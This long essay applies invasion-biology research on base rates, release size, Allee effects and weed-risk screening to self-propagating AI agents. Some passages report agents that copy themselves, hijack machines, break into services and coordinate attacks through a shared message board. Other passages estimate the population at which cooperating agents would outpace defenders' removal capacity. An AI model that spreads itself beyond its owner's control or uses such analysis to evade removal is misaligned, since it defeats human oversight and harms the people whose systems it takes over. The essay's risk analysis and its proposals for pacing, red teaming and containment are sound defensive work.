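Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that each release of a dangerous model has a 10% chance of turning harmful, and that releases of other models are always harmless. The average chance of harm per release is then 1%. If releases were independent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome from 100 releases would be about 63%. Here it is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless however many times it is released. But if the model is dangerous, about ten of the 100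 releases will turn harmful. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of any harm, while understating how large and how difficult to handle that harm would be.

If people make the same hundred releases with ten unrelated models, ten releases each, the chance of at least one harmful outcome rises to about 49%, because each model adds an independent chance of harm. In practice, models from different developers are somewhat related, since many learn from similar data and run in the same popular harnesses, so the true figure would lie between the single-model figure and 49%.

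Shared traits also make experience with a model more informative. After 20 harmless releases of the model in the example, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.3%. This lower estimate applies only to that model, and only while conditions stay the same. A model whose releases were harmless in spring could gain the ability to spread in autumn by reading about newly published weaknesses, as the Toronto worm did, and all of its copies would gain it at about the same time.

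Established invaders may also make it easier for other species to follow. Ecologists call this idea invasional meltdown, and 77% of the 30 tests that Jeschke and colleagues found supported it. Agents that left behind hijacked machines, or notes on how they got in, might help later agents in a similar way.

### A base rate for AI agents

Estimating a rate for agents requires first deciding which releases to count. People start huge numbers of ordinary AI agents, and hardly any try to copy themselves. Dividing the known incidents by that total would give a rate close to zero, but most of those agents couldn't have spread if they had tried, so the rate would be a poor guide to the risk from an agent that could. An estimate of the risk from rabbits would have the same flaw if it included every animal that arrived in a cage and stayed there.

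Very few self-propagating agents have run outside a closed test. The clearest cases are the lineages on Spore.fun. No known case is harmful if "harmful" requires an established population, but the July break-in at Hugging Face counts as one if damage alone is enough.

Finding no harmful cases among a small number of releases is only weak evidence that the rate of harm is low. If the true rate were 3%, 100 releases in a row would have about a 5% chance of all being harmless. As a rule of thumb, n harmless releases in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 harmless releases, and below 0.1% about 3,000. The releases would have to be independent, so 300 copies of one model would not be enough.

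There is no good reason to think that the share of introduced species that turn harmful would also hold for AI agents. Every introduced species comes from a line that has survived outdoors for a very long time, whereas most agents depend on accounts and computers that somebody pays for, which suggests a lower rate for agents. On the other hand, a person who builds an agent to spread has selected it for that purpose, much as fur traders selected mink, and a developer can improve a failed agent and release it again the next day. Any single estimate of the chance that a self-propagating agent turns harmful would currently be a guess.

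Still, most releases would probably do no harm. Even on the higher estimates, 84 of every 100 introduced species have no recorded significant impact. But the share of harmful releases isn't enough to decide whether to allow them, because it leaves out how much harm they do. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example of the chytrid fungus, a single lineage of which threatens many amphibian species around the world. The benefits can also come largely from a few introductions. Pearson notes that rice, maize and wheat all feed people far from where the crops originated, and a ban on introductions would have prevented that too.

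A simple calculation shows how the share and the stakes combine. Suppose a harmless release brings a benefit B, and a harmful one does damage H. Releases then pay off on average only if

H < B × (1 − p)/p.

At p = 1%, the damage from a harmful release can be up to 99 times the benefit of a harmless one. At 16%, it can be only about five times. A regulator who relied on the tens rule when the true share was 16% would accept almost twenty times too much damage. For an agent that might never be fully removed, H could be very large, and then even a small p would argue against release. For an agent that stops when its owner closes an account, H may be small enough that a fairly high p is acceptable. The remark that "most releases do no harm" fits both cases, so it supports neither a general permission nor a general ban. (The base rate also determines how many false alarms a screening test produces.)

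Better estimates would need records that biologists mostly lack. The most important is a list of releases compiled before anyone knows how they turn out, so that failures are counted too. Each entry would give the model, the harness, the permissions and money the agent started with, and the number of copies. Someone would then have to check at fixed intervals whether any copies were still running, were running without their owner's support, had reached new hosts, or had done damage. These checks follow the stages of invasion and would produce useful figures long before there were enough harmful cases to count directly. The rates for each stage would have to come from the same set of releases, because rates from different sources may not combine correctly. In Jeschke and Pyšek's averages, about 40% of introduced species establish and about 25% of established ones do harm, which implies that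 10% of introduced species do harm. Their direct average was 16%, because different studies supplied each figure.

The list would also have to record how thoroughly anyone searched for each agent after its release. An agent that nobody has noticed since then may have stopped within an hour, or it may still be running on a few hundred television boxes. News reports will be a poor substitute, because journalists cover break-ins and not agents that run out of money on their second day. A register would miss most releases of open-weight models, and people who release agents to do damage won't register them. Any rate of harm calculated from it would describe only authorised releases, and would probably be too low for the rest.

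## Does it matter how many are released at once?

A release of 1,000 individuals is more likely to succeed than a release of ten, and biologists have measured how much more. Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that people introduce and how often they introduce them. The same total can arrive in different ways. Austin's shipment brought 24 rabbits to one place at one time. A port that receives two stray beetles a month for a year also gets 24 individuals, but in twelve introductions.

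### Numbers and establishment

*An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control*, a review of natural enemies released against pests, describes propagule pressure as the most consistent predictor of establishment. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 96 results from 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. On average, larger introductions were more likely to establish in every subset of the data, from field plots to worldwide surveys. The team wrote that very few other factors, if any, have such universal support, though they didn't rank propagule pressure against other predictors.

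In 11 of the studies, experimenters set the founding numbers. Releasing ten times as many individuals raised the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) about 11-fold. If a group of ten had a 20% chance, for example, a group of 100 would have a chance of about 74%. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals, with little more gained above that. Austin's 24 rabbits and Portland's 70 starlings both fell within that range, but only the rabbits lasted. Cassey and colleagues advise keeping releases of unwanted species to fewer than ten individuals, and preferably to zero. However, the experiments used a lenient test, counting a population as established if it was still alive after a set period of more than one generation.

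The number of individuals released consistently predicts whether a species establishes, but it can leave much of the variation in outcomes unexplained. After Moulton and Cropper questioned whether this number matters in birds, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* reanalysed their 832 introductions and found a strong positive effect. However, the number released explained only about an eighth of the variation in outcomes. Including the type of bird and the place raised that to nearly half.

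Larger groups would do better even if their members had nothing to do with each other. Suppose each of n individuals has the same chance q of founding a population, whatever happens to the rest. All n fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so, as with repeated releases, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 3%, 10 individuals have a 26% chance and 100 have a 95% chance, so most of the increase again comes between 10 and 100.

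Agents may fit the formula less well than animals, because copies of one model share its flaws and often run on the same cloud account. A larger group of animals also tends to have more genetic variety, which helps a population adapt, whereas extra identical copies of a model add no variety.

Splitting a release into several smaller ones can also help a population. *Parsing propagule pressure* simulated introductions to an unfamiliar environment and found that populations introduced in more separate groups were more likely to be present in the seventh generation. But three generations after the last arrival, populations from fewer introductions did better. A population that still receives newcomers can look established when it isn't, and so can a group of agents whose owner keeps restarting the ones that fail.

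### The Allee effect

Individuals often help each other. In 1932, as Crawley and Tanaka recount, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now use the term Allee effect for lower growth per individual when a population is small. Under a strong Allee effect, a population below a threshold size shrinks and usually dies out.

The spongy moth, formerly known as the gypsy moth, is probably the best-measured example. In 1869 Étienne Trouvelot brought its eggs to Medford, Massachusetts, where some of the caterpillars apparently escaped from his backyard. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) reports that the moth has stripped the leaves from more than 36 million hectares of US forest since 1924. Females of the North American population can't fly. They release a scent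 to attract males, and where males are scarce, many females never mate.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose each male has a 10% chance of finding a given female, and each mated female leaves two surviving daughters. The population then holds steady if half the females mate. With n males searching independently, a female's chance of mating is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 47% for six males and 52% for seven. So a colony with six males shrinks and one with seven grows, even though the moths are identical. The formula is the same as before, but here it gives each female's chance of breeding, so growth per individual rises with the size of the colony.

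Field records fit this pattern. Between 1974 and 1996, traps in Washington State, where the moth had not established itself, detected 192 potential colonies. Of these, 162 died out without treatment, 123 of them within a year. About 80% of colonies failed when traps had caught no more than two males each, and half failed at five or six males. Almost all colonies with more than seven males established themselves. The threshold varies by place and year. Tobin and colleagues report thresholds from 2 to 21 males per trapping area along the edge of the moth's main range.

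### Eradication without killing every moth

Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to records of isolated moth colonies and found that killing more than 80% of a small colony was enough to eradicate it, because chance and the Allee effect would eliminate the survivors. Planners used to assume that they had to remove every individual. Digger magazine reported that officials in Oregon sprayed an area near Portland three times with a bacterial insecticide, and that later trapping appeared to show the moth population there was gone. If Liebhold and Bascompte are right, the spray could have worked without reaching every caterpillar.

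Another treatment, mating disruption, kills no moths. Aircraft scatter plastic flakes that give off a synthetic version of the female's scent, and males waste time following it. This has eradicated sparse populations. In the example above, suppose the flakes cut each male's chance of finding a given female from 10% to 5%. The threshold then rises from seven males to 14, and a colony with ten males shrinks by about 20% in a generation instead of growing by about 30%. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, propose looking for ways to strengthen Allee effects in other invaders, or to create new ones.

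The method works best on isolated colonies. Walter and Liebhold (2023), in *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread*, explain that newcomers can raise a colony's numbers back above the threshold. Storms probably helped the moth invade eastern Wisconsin by blowing males across Lake Michigan.

### A threshold for cooperating agents

In the pooled studies, the number released had a weaker effect on plants than on animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce alone. AI agents are more like plants in this respect, since they don't need a mate. The Toronto worm spread through its test network from a single machine. An Allee effect among agents would therefore need another cause, most likely cooperation. In the July incident, agents set up a message board on OpenAI's systems, where they shared vulnerabilities and coordinated attacks.

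Crawley and Tanaka calculated how cooperation would affect a population's growth. When every agent works alone, the population grows only if each agent's chance of success exceeds μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost in each interval and κ is the number of agents that a success adds. Starting with more agents doesn't change whether the population grows, because additions and losses rise in proportion.

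In the cooperative model, all N agents work on one shared attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ agents for every agent already present. The growth equation becomes

τ · dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).

The critical success probability is still μ/κ, but now a larger group can reach it when a smaller one can't.

To find how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, and multiplies the work by a constant factor. They also assume that useful work is proportional to the number of agents, which requires the agents to divide the search and share what they find. Together these assumptions give

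p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where N₀ is the number of agents tested and p₀ is their success rate. The exponent β is the collaboration gain. If each extra level solves a tenth of the remaining failures and takes 20 times the work, β is about 0.035. Going from 16 agents to 320 then pays for one more level. If the 16 agents failed 90% of the time, the 320 would fail about 81% of the time.

Setting p(N) equal to the critical success probability, c = μ/κ, gives the critical population:

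N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − c)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10, while growth requires 0.20. The ratio in brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. With a gain of 0.035, the exponent is about 28.6. Raising 1.125 to that power gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents.

Suppose each success adds half as many agents as are already present, and 10% of agents disappear in each interval. A group of 16 adds an average of 0.8 agents per interval and loses 1.6, so it dies out. A group of 1,000 has a success rate of about 22%, so it adds about 111 agents and loses 100. At 10,000, the success rate is about 28%, and the group adds about 1,410 agents and loses 1,000. Growth is slow just above the threshold, so defenders would have some time to respond if they were tracking the number of agents.

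### How firm is the figure of 463?

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs because the exponent is large. If the gain doubles to 0.07, the exponent halves and the threshold falls to about 86. If the critical success probability rises to 0.25, the ratio becomes 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the threshold rises to about 2,930.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
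| Collaboration gain doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Critical success raised from 0.20 to 0.25 | 2,930 |
| Critical success lowered from 0.20 to 0.15 | 82 |
| Success of 16 agents raised from 0.10 to 0.15 | 90 |

Sampling error matters just as much. If 16 agents succeed in 10 of 100 attempts, their true success rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%. With everything else fixed, the threshold would be about 1,600 at 6% and about 46 at 17%.

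Nobody has measured the collaboration gain for the task of adding agents. The closest data are OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, run as 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a benchmark that asks for working exploits of known software flaws, Crawley and Tanaka fitted gains of 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the model's reasoning setting. In their example, those two gains give thresholds of about 1,780 and 88 respectively. On difficult web searches, the gains were larger, at 0.113 to 0.328. Each fit uses only three points, and many other curves would pass near them, so Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data do not rule out their formula.

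A gain of 0.035 is also low. Suppose 16 agents made independent attempts at a barrier that any one of them could open for all the others, with a combined 10% chance of success. By the formula 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, 34 agents would have a 20% chance, whereas the example needs 463 agents for the same chance. One possible reason for the low gain is that copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so extra copies mostly repeat the same mistakes. A group of different models might have a higher gain and therefore a lower threshold.

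The assumption of constant losses could be wrong in either direction. If larger populations attract more attention, the threshold would be higher. But defenders can run out of capacity. A security team that can remove at most 50 agents a day removes half of a population of 100 but only 5% of a population of 1,000. A similar limit can cause Allee effects in animals, because predators can eat only so much. This limit would work against defenders even if the agents never cooperated.

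Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources never run short and that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already present. The second assumption is plausible if one discovery, such as a flaw in a widely used program, lets every agent set up others in parallel. It is much less plausible if success means hijacking one account with room for 50 agents, because each success then adds 50 however large the group is, while losses grow with the group. With a 20% success rate and 10% losses, such a population would add an average of ten agents per interval before losses. Its growth would slow as it got larger and stop at about 100 agents, when losses matched gains.

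Cooperation may become less effective as a group grows. If the agents duplicate some of each other's work, the example's threshold rises to about 1,714 under one set of assumptions. If a shared channel limits how much useful work they can do, the threshold rises to about 550, but no group is large enough if the gain is below about 0.026. The lowest gain on the exploit benchmark was just under 0.026. If agents in large groups get in each other's way and the groups can't split up, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

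The figure of 463 has little value as a prediction, and Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy theory. Its qualitative result is better supported. If success improves with numbers and a success benefits the whole group, a test on a few agents can't show that thousands would be safe. The threshold can also fall from one model to the next as capabilities improve. Releasing even one agent is unsafe if it can exceed the critical success probability alone, as the worm apparently did in its test network.

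The same sensitivity could help defenders. If they removed agents 25% faster, the critical success probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, and the threshold would rise more than sixfold. Interfering with the agents' communication would be a counterpart to mating disruption. If closing their message boards, or filling them with false leads, halved the collaboration gain, the threshold would rise to about 13,400, and a population of 10,000 that had been growing would start to shrink. No one has tried this on a spreading population of agents, and it would have little effect on agents that could each propagate alone.

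### Testing larger groups

Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing and ecological red teaming. Under population pacing, a developer would increase the number of agents it runs together in steps, starting in controlled environments, and measure at each step how their hacking ability changes. It would estimate the critical population, keep deployments below it, and repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. Ecological red teaming would supply the measurements. Red teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Existing tests of groups of agents keep the number of agents fixed, but the new tests would assess whether a group could increase its own numbers, how many agents the captured resources could support, and how quickly defenders would shut down unauthorised ones.

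Published tests can involve far fewer agents than developers run at once. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on hacking tasks stop at 16 agents, but in 2026 the company ran about 10,000, roughly 625 times as many, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. The two tasks are different, and nothing suggests that the 10,000 agents were close to spreading. A developer that repeatedly doubled its test groups from 16 would pass 10,000 after ten doublings.

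Such tests would be expensive. In the example, success rises from 10% with 16 agents to about 18% with 256. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 270 attempts at each size, or about 69,000 agent runs for the larger group alone. Testing on easier tasks would cost less, but the gain from adding agents can differ a lot between tasks, as the web-search results show.

A small trial release would limit the damage if something went wrong, but its failure to spread would be weak evidence about a full release. A group below its threshold should die out by itself, even if a larger group would spread. Someone who released five pairs of moths in Washington and saw them die out would have learned very little about what 500 pairs would do.

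Pacing also depends on someone controlling the total number of agents released. If thirty companies each release 16 agents, the total of 480 is above the example's threshold if the agents can find one another and cooperate. Agents that can start helpers on their owner's account may also pass the threshold, even if the owner released only a few. A limit would therefore have to count those helpers and restrict contact with other owners' agents.

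## How well does scoring a species before import work?

A limit on numbers matters only for species that someone has decided to let in. Keeping dangerous species out is safer, if anyone can tell in advance which ones they are. Australia has tried to do this for plants since 1997. Before then, people could import any plant that was not on a prohibited list, which consisted of species with a bad record abroad or known pests and diseases. A government review in 1996 found that the list did too little to keep out new weeds, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. The government then barred every new plant species until assessors had judged it unlikely to become a weed.

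Australia's assessors use the Weed Risk Assessment, a questionnaire that Pheloung, Williams and Halloy described in a 1999 paper. It covers only plants that someone asks to import, which are a large part of the problem but not all of it. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) reports that people brought in about 67% of Australia's naturalised plant species for ornament or agriculture. The system also largely ignores species already in the country. When the department reviewed its permitted list in 2006, it kept every species that was already growing in Australia and not under official control.

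### From 49 answers to a decision

The questionnaire has 49 questions in eight groups. The first three groups cover the plant's history and geography: how far people have domesticated it, whether Australia's climate suits it, and whether it is a weed elsewhere. The other five cover its biology: unwelcome traits such as thorns or poison, plant type (a grass gets an extra point), reproduction, dispersal and persistence.

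Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, explains that a "yes" to a question about a weedy trait usually adds one point, while a "no" scores either zero or minus one. A highly domesticated plant loses three points. The assessors accept a plant if its total is below 1 and reject it if the total is above 6. A total from 1 to 6 means "evaluate further", and they keep the plant out in the meantime.

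The table scores two imaginary garden shrubs using the point values that Smith lists. All the other answers are assumed to score zero.

| Question | Wild shrub, little studied | Domesticated shrub, well studied |
|---|---|---|
| Does the climate suit it? (two questions) | yes, +4 | yes, +4 |
| Do people spread it on purpose? | yes, +1 | yes, +1 |
| Does it produce viable seed? | yes, +1 | yes, +1 |
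| Does it have thorns, spines or burrs? | yes, +1 | no, 0 |
| Is it highly domesticated? | no, 0 | yes, −3 |
| Does it travel as a contaminant of produce? | unknown, 0 | no, −1 |
| Does it regrow from broken pieces? | unknown, 0 | no, −1 |
| Does it produce seed prolifically? | unknown, 0 | no, −1 |
| Total | 7, reject | 0, accept |

Both shrubs score 6 points on the first three rows, although nothing in those rows is unusual for a garden plant. An importer therefore has to show that a plant lacks weedy traits to get it accepted. If someone studied the wild shrub and found that the last three answers were "no", its total would fall to 4 and the assessors would look at it again.

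Assessors can reach a decision with as few as ten answers. An unanswered question normally scores zero, but the two climate questions each score the maximum of two points when the answer is unknown. Missing information can therefore make rejection more likely, both by adding climate points and by leaving out answers that would have subtracted points. Smith checked 359 completed questionnaires and found that accepted plants had more answers than rejected ones. Harmless plants that the system rejected had the fewest, 23 on average, so some may have been rejected mainly because little was known about them.

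Adding up points also assumes that each question measures something different. Smith found groups of questions whose answers usually agree, so one trait can count twice. For instance, a highly domesticated plant is nearly always one that people spread on purpose, so it loses three points for being domesticated and gains one for being spread.

### Accuracy in tests

Before Australia adopted the system, its developers tested it on 370 species already growing there. The results depended on who decided which species were weeds. The system rejected outright 70% of the species that a panel of weed managers considered weeds, and accepted 54% of those the panel considered harmless. When published weed lists were the standard, it rejected 75% of weeds and accepted 40% of harmless plants. The panel considered half of the 134 species missing from those lists to be weeds.

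Results elsewhere were better. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of the system in temperate and tropical regions, on islands and on continents. On average, the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of harmless plants. It rejected some of the other harmless plants and left the rest undecided.

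Screening can leave many cases undecided. Pheloung's *Use of the weed risk assessment tool* reports that Australia assessed nearly 1,000 proposals between 1997 and 2003, refusing 30%, allowing 46% and leaving 23% undecided. Pheloung notes that settling these cases could require experiments. Smith wanted to abolish the undecided category because such experiments are slow and expensive, and hazardous if someone grows the plant in Australia. A cheaper remedy is a second, shorter screening of the undecided plants, which Daehler and colleagues developed for Hawaii and other Pacific islands in 2004. Gordon's *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (2008) reports that a second screening cut the undecided share from 27% to 10% across the tests.

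Results varied widely between plant families. Judged by the published lists, the system caught 95% of weeds in the daisy family and 70% of weedy grasses in Smith's analysis, but it accepted no harmless species from either family. It left 85% of legumes for further evaluation. The sample included few harmless daisies or grasses, so the zero acceptance rates are imprecise. But pasture companies mostly want to import grasses and legumes, so the system was least useful for some of the plants it would most often be used to assess.

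Lonsdale doubts that the scoring systems would be as accurate in real use as in tests, and compares the tests with trials of medical screening. In a good medical trial, the people applying the test don't know who has the disease. Weed assessors often know that a species is notorious, which could influence their answers to the questions that call for judgement. Researchers have also tended to test a system on some of the same species they used to develop it, and to drop species for which information was missing, which may well be the hard cases.

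Some of the information also comes from the wrong country. A plant that has escaped its natural enemies often grows larger and sets more seed abroad than at home. If a tester measures those traits in the invaded country, the plant will look weedier than it would have to an assessor before export. Some of the plants counted as harmless in a test may also not have spread yet.

These flaws probably make the system look more accurate than it is, but they don't show that it is useless, and several independent teams have got similar results with it. Smith adds that the original test could not include plants that were imported and then died out, because nobody had reliable records of them. The test therefore measured how well the questionnaire separates weeds from other plants that had survived in Australia, whereas border officials must also use it on plants that would die out. *Lessons learned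 from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* points out that tests in different countries are also hard to compare, because they used different proportions of weeds and required different amounts of evidence to answer a question.

### A record of invading elsewhere

Much of the system's predictive power comes from asking whether the plant is already a weed somewhere else. Smith describes its predictions as based mainly on history and geography, with the biological answers used to adjust them. Smith also tested individual biological questions, allowing for the traits that related plants share. Only two questions separated weeds from harmless plants in all three of the large plant groups examined: whether people are likely to spread the plant by accident, and whether its seeds or fragments travel by water.

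Scoring can work quite well using only a species' history and climate. *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016) reports an unpublished test by Reuben Keller on all 154 foreign freshwater fish species known to have been introduced to the mainland United States. Keller considered only whether each species had established itself elsewhere and how closely the climate of its home range matched the American one. The table shows how many species this method would have labelled invasive when they were first recorded in the country.

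| What the fish went on to do | Labelled invasive in advance |
|---|---|
| Failed to establish | 16% |
| Established without impact | 22% |
| Established with minor impact | 62% |
| Established with major impact | 74% |

The US Fish and Wildlife Service uses a similar method that also covers whether the species carries disease, and it can assess a species in a few hours. Lodge and colleagues suggest using this kind of quick check before a fuller assessment. The check would still have passed about a quarter of the fish that later did major damage.

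A clean record means little if nobody has ever moved the species. The first country to import it has no foreign experience to consult, and neither would the first people to release a new kind of AI agent. A bad record shows that the species spread in another place after some number of introductions, and both the place and the number may be different this time. Lonsdale's broader criticism is that scoring systems concentrate on the species, whereas the outcome also depends on the environment and on chance, including how many individuals arrive.

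### Why most rejected plants may be harmless

If a screening system catches 90% of weeds and wrongly rejects only 10% of harmless plants, the share of rejected plants that are weeds still depends on the base rate of weeds among the candidates, so it may not be nine in ten. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune raised this objection to the Australian system in a 1999 paper, *When to ignore advice*, and Smith also worked through the problem in a thesis.

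If 1 import in 100 is a weed, then 1,000 candidates include 10 weeds and 990 harmless plants. The system rejects 9 of the weeds and 99 of the harmless plants. Only 9 of the 108 rejections, or about 8%, are correct. If 1 in 4 is a weed, the same system rejects 225 weeds and 75 harmless plants, and 75% of its rejections are correct. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of weeds caught and f the share of harmless plants wrongly rejected, the share of rejections that are correct is

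sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

Whether to act on a rejection also depends on H, the damage from a weed, and B, the value of a harmless plant. In the first case, rejecting 108 plants avoids 9H and gives up 99B, so it is justified only if H is more than 11 times B. For a complete ban without screening, H would have to be more than 99 times B. Screening puts most of the weeds into a much smaller group, where a ban is easier to justify, even though it doesn't prove that the rejected plants are weeds.

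In the first case, 892 plants pass the screening, including one weed. If a weed did more than 891 times as much harm as a harmless plant does good, even these plants would not be worth the risk. So the score should change the decision only when the ratio of H to B is between 11 and 891. Below that range it would be better to admit every plant, and above it to admit none. If 1 import in 4 is a weed, the range is one third to 27. Screening is therefore most useful for moderate harms. If the harm is large enough, no realistic score would justify an import.

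The 10% figure for wrong rejections is generous to the screening, so the next table also shows results for 30%. The average in Gordon and colleagues' comparison would imply that higher figure if every undecided plant were kept out.

| Share of imports that are weeds | Correct rejections, if 10% of harmless plants are rejected | Rejection pays if H/B is above | Correct rejections, if 30% are rejected | Rejection pays if H/B is above |
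|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 11 | 3% | 33 |
| 2% | 16% | 5.4 | 6% | 16 |
| 5.4% | 34% | 1.9 | 15% | 5.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 1 |

Smith's example assumes a base rate of 2% and an accuracy of 85% for both weeds and harmless plants. Of every 1,000 candidates, the system would then reject 164, of which 17 would have become weeds, and admit 836, of which 3 would become weeds. If a system is equally accurate on both kinds of plant, most of its rejections are correct only when its accuracy is above 1 minus the base rate, which is more than 94% at Smith's highest plausible base rate of 5.6%. The Australian system has not come close to that accuracy on harmless plants in any test.

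It is not clear which row of the table describes Australia. Pheloung reports that people have intentionally introduced about 30,000 plant species and that about 300 have become serious weeds. That is 1%, as the tens rule would suggest, although some of the 300 may have arrived by accident and more species may still spread. The rate is much higher for some groups. Smith cites a 1994 study by Lonsdale of 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia as pasture, 13% of which became weeds.

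If 1% of the plants proposed for import were weeds, and the system refused 90% of weeds and 10% of harmless plants, Australia would have refused about 11% of proposals. It actually refused 30%. That would fit a base rate of 25%, but it would also fit a base rate of 1% if the system wrongly refused about 29% of harmless plants. The second explanation seems more likely, because the system failed to accept many harmless plants in tests. If so, only about 3% of the refusals kept out a real weed. Nobody has measured the base rate of harmful AI agents, so even with a test of known accuracy, nobody could yet say how many rejections would be mistaken.

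### Does screening pay?

The strongest reply to this objection is economic. In *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007) accepted that screening excludes many harmless species for each invasive one, but found that screening Australia's trade in ornamental plants still produced a net benefit.

*More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006) reports that the Australian ornamental plant industry was worth about US$4 billion, including about $2.5 billion for imported plants. Invasive plants caused just over $2 billion of damage, while screening cost less than $300,000. The study assumed that 5.4% of introduced species become invasive. Lodge said that the study's estimate of damage was very low and its estimate of the plants' value probably quite high. The damage figure was mostly herbicide costs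 and left out lost recreation and the time people spend pulling weeds.

These totals allow a rough check against the table. If 5.4% of species did all the damage and the other 94.6% produced all the value, the average invader would cost about 14 times what the average harmless plant was worth. At that base rate, rejection is worthwhile when the ratio is above 5.8, even if the system wrongly rejects 30% of harmless plants. If half of the damage came from weeds that arrived another way, the ratio would still be 7. Screening would then still be worthwhile, but only narrowly, and a base rate of 1% would require a new calculation with different values.

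The average probably overstates what the country loses by refusing a harmless plant. Lodge and colleagues argue that a wider choice of species adds little to the total value of the trade, because consumers' spending isn't limited by a lack of choice. A gardener who can't buy one shrub will usually buy another. Similarly, fewer than 1% of the pasture plants in Lonsdale's count turned out to be useful without also causing weed problems, so farmers would have lost almost nothing if most of those species had been refused. Lonsdale suggested admitting only plants that are likely to be useful, which may be easier to predict than weediness. Smith thought the idea was too radical to be accepted at the time.

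A country loses more by refusing a species that has no good substitute. A new grain that could feed a dry region is worth far more than another flowering shrub, so an average over the nursery trade is a poor estimate of the grain's value.

Later estimates also favour screening. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an analysis in which the Australian system became profitable within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. For reptiles and amphibians entering the United States, a study described in UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* put the net benefit of screening at about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, if the species that establish have mid-range impacts. But the support is less independent than it looks, because Keller, Lodge and Finnoff all co-wrote the 2016 review that repeats their conclusion.

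*Weed risk assessment*, a review that draws on statistics, economics and psychology, concludes that screening systems are usually not accurate enough when weeds are rare, even after taking costs and benefits into account. It adds that a weed's harm is hard to measure objectively and that expert judgement is subject to biases. Supporters and critics of screening agree on the arithmetic but differ about the base rate and about how much more a weed costs than a harmless plant is worth, and the evidence for both figures is weak. The economic case for screening seems stronger for ornamental plants in Australia, where the damage is large and substitutes are plentiful, but that doesn't mean screening would pay for every kind of import.

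Refusing to let a plant in also harms some people and benefits others. The importer loses a sale immediately, while farmers and park managers benefit only later, by not having to fight a weed they will never hear about. Because nobody can identify which refusals were correct, importers will probably always have the more concrete complaint. This is one reason to record the evidence behind each refusal and let the importer submit more evidence later.

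### Models built from traits

Researchers can also use a statistical program, rather than expert judgment, to choose which traits to score and how much weight to give them. They give the program the traits of many species and whether each became invasive, and it finds the combinations that best separate invaders from the rest. Lodge and colleagues report accuracies of 75% to 92% across questionnaires and statistical tools, so neither approach is clearly more accurate. The statistical tools need far less information, typically one to seven traits per species. Researchers built one for fish in the North American Great Lakes within a year and used it to screen more than 750 species that were not yet in trade there. Expert questionnaires may also be longer than necessary. Lonsdale cites work by Caley and Kuhnert showing that assessors could drop most of the Australian questions with little loss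 of accuracy.

Pabst, Sousa and Capinha (2026), in *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential*, collected 26 traits for 184 mosquito species that carry human diseases. The traits include where the species breed, whether their eggs survive drying out, and the climate of their home range. They tested their model for establishment, which combines many decision trees, on each species after training it on all the others. Given one species that had established itself abroad and one that had not, the model ranked them correctly about four times out of five, compared with half the time for guessing.

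The data for the model had large gaps, so Pabst and colleagues excluded 15 species they knew too little about and used statistical estimates to fill in missing traits for others. The excluded species are presumably the least studied, and one of them could be the next unexpected invader. The Australian questionnaire can count missing information as a reason for caution, whereas an estimated trait looks much like a known one once it is in the data.

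A more serious difficulty is that past invasions reflect people's behaviour as well as the species' abilities. Only 46 of the species had reached a new region, and 29 of those had established themselves. The model for establishment included all 169 remaining species and counted those that nobody had ever moved as not established, though some of them might do very well abroad. Adding the size and location of each species' home range improved the predictions, but those facts partly indicate which mosquitoes live near busy trade routes. If trade routes change, the model may underrate species that have never been transported. The researchers ran separate models for the period since 1950 to reduce this problem, but those are still based on past shipping.

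The model also stops at whether a mosquito becomes established and does not estimate how much disease it would spread. A health agency would have to assess that separately before deciding where to put its traps.

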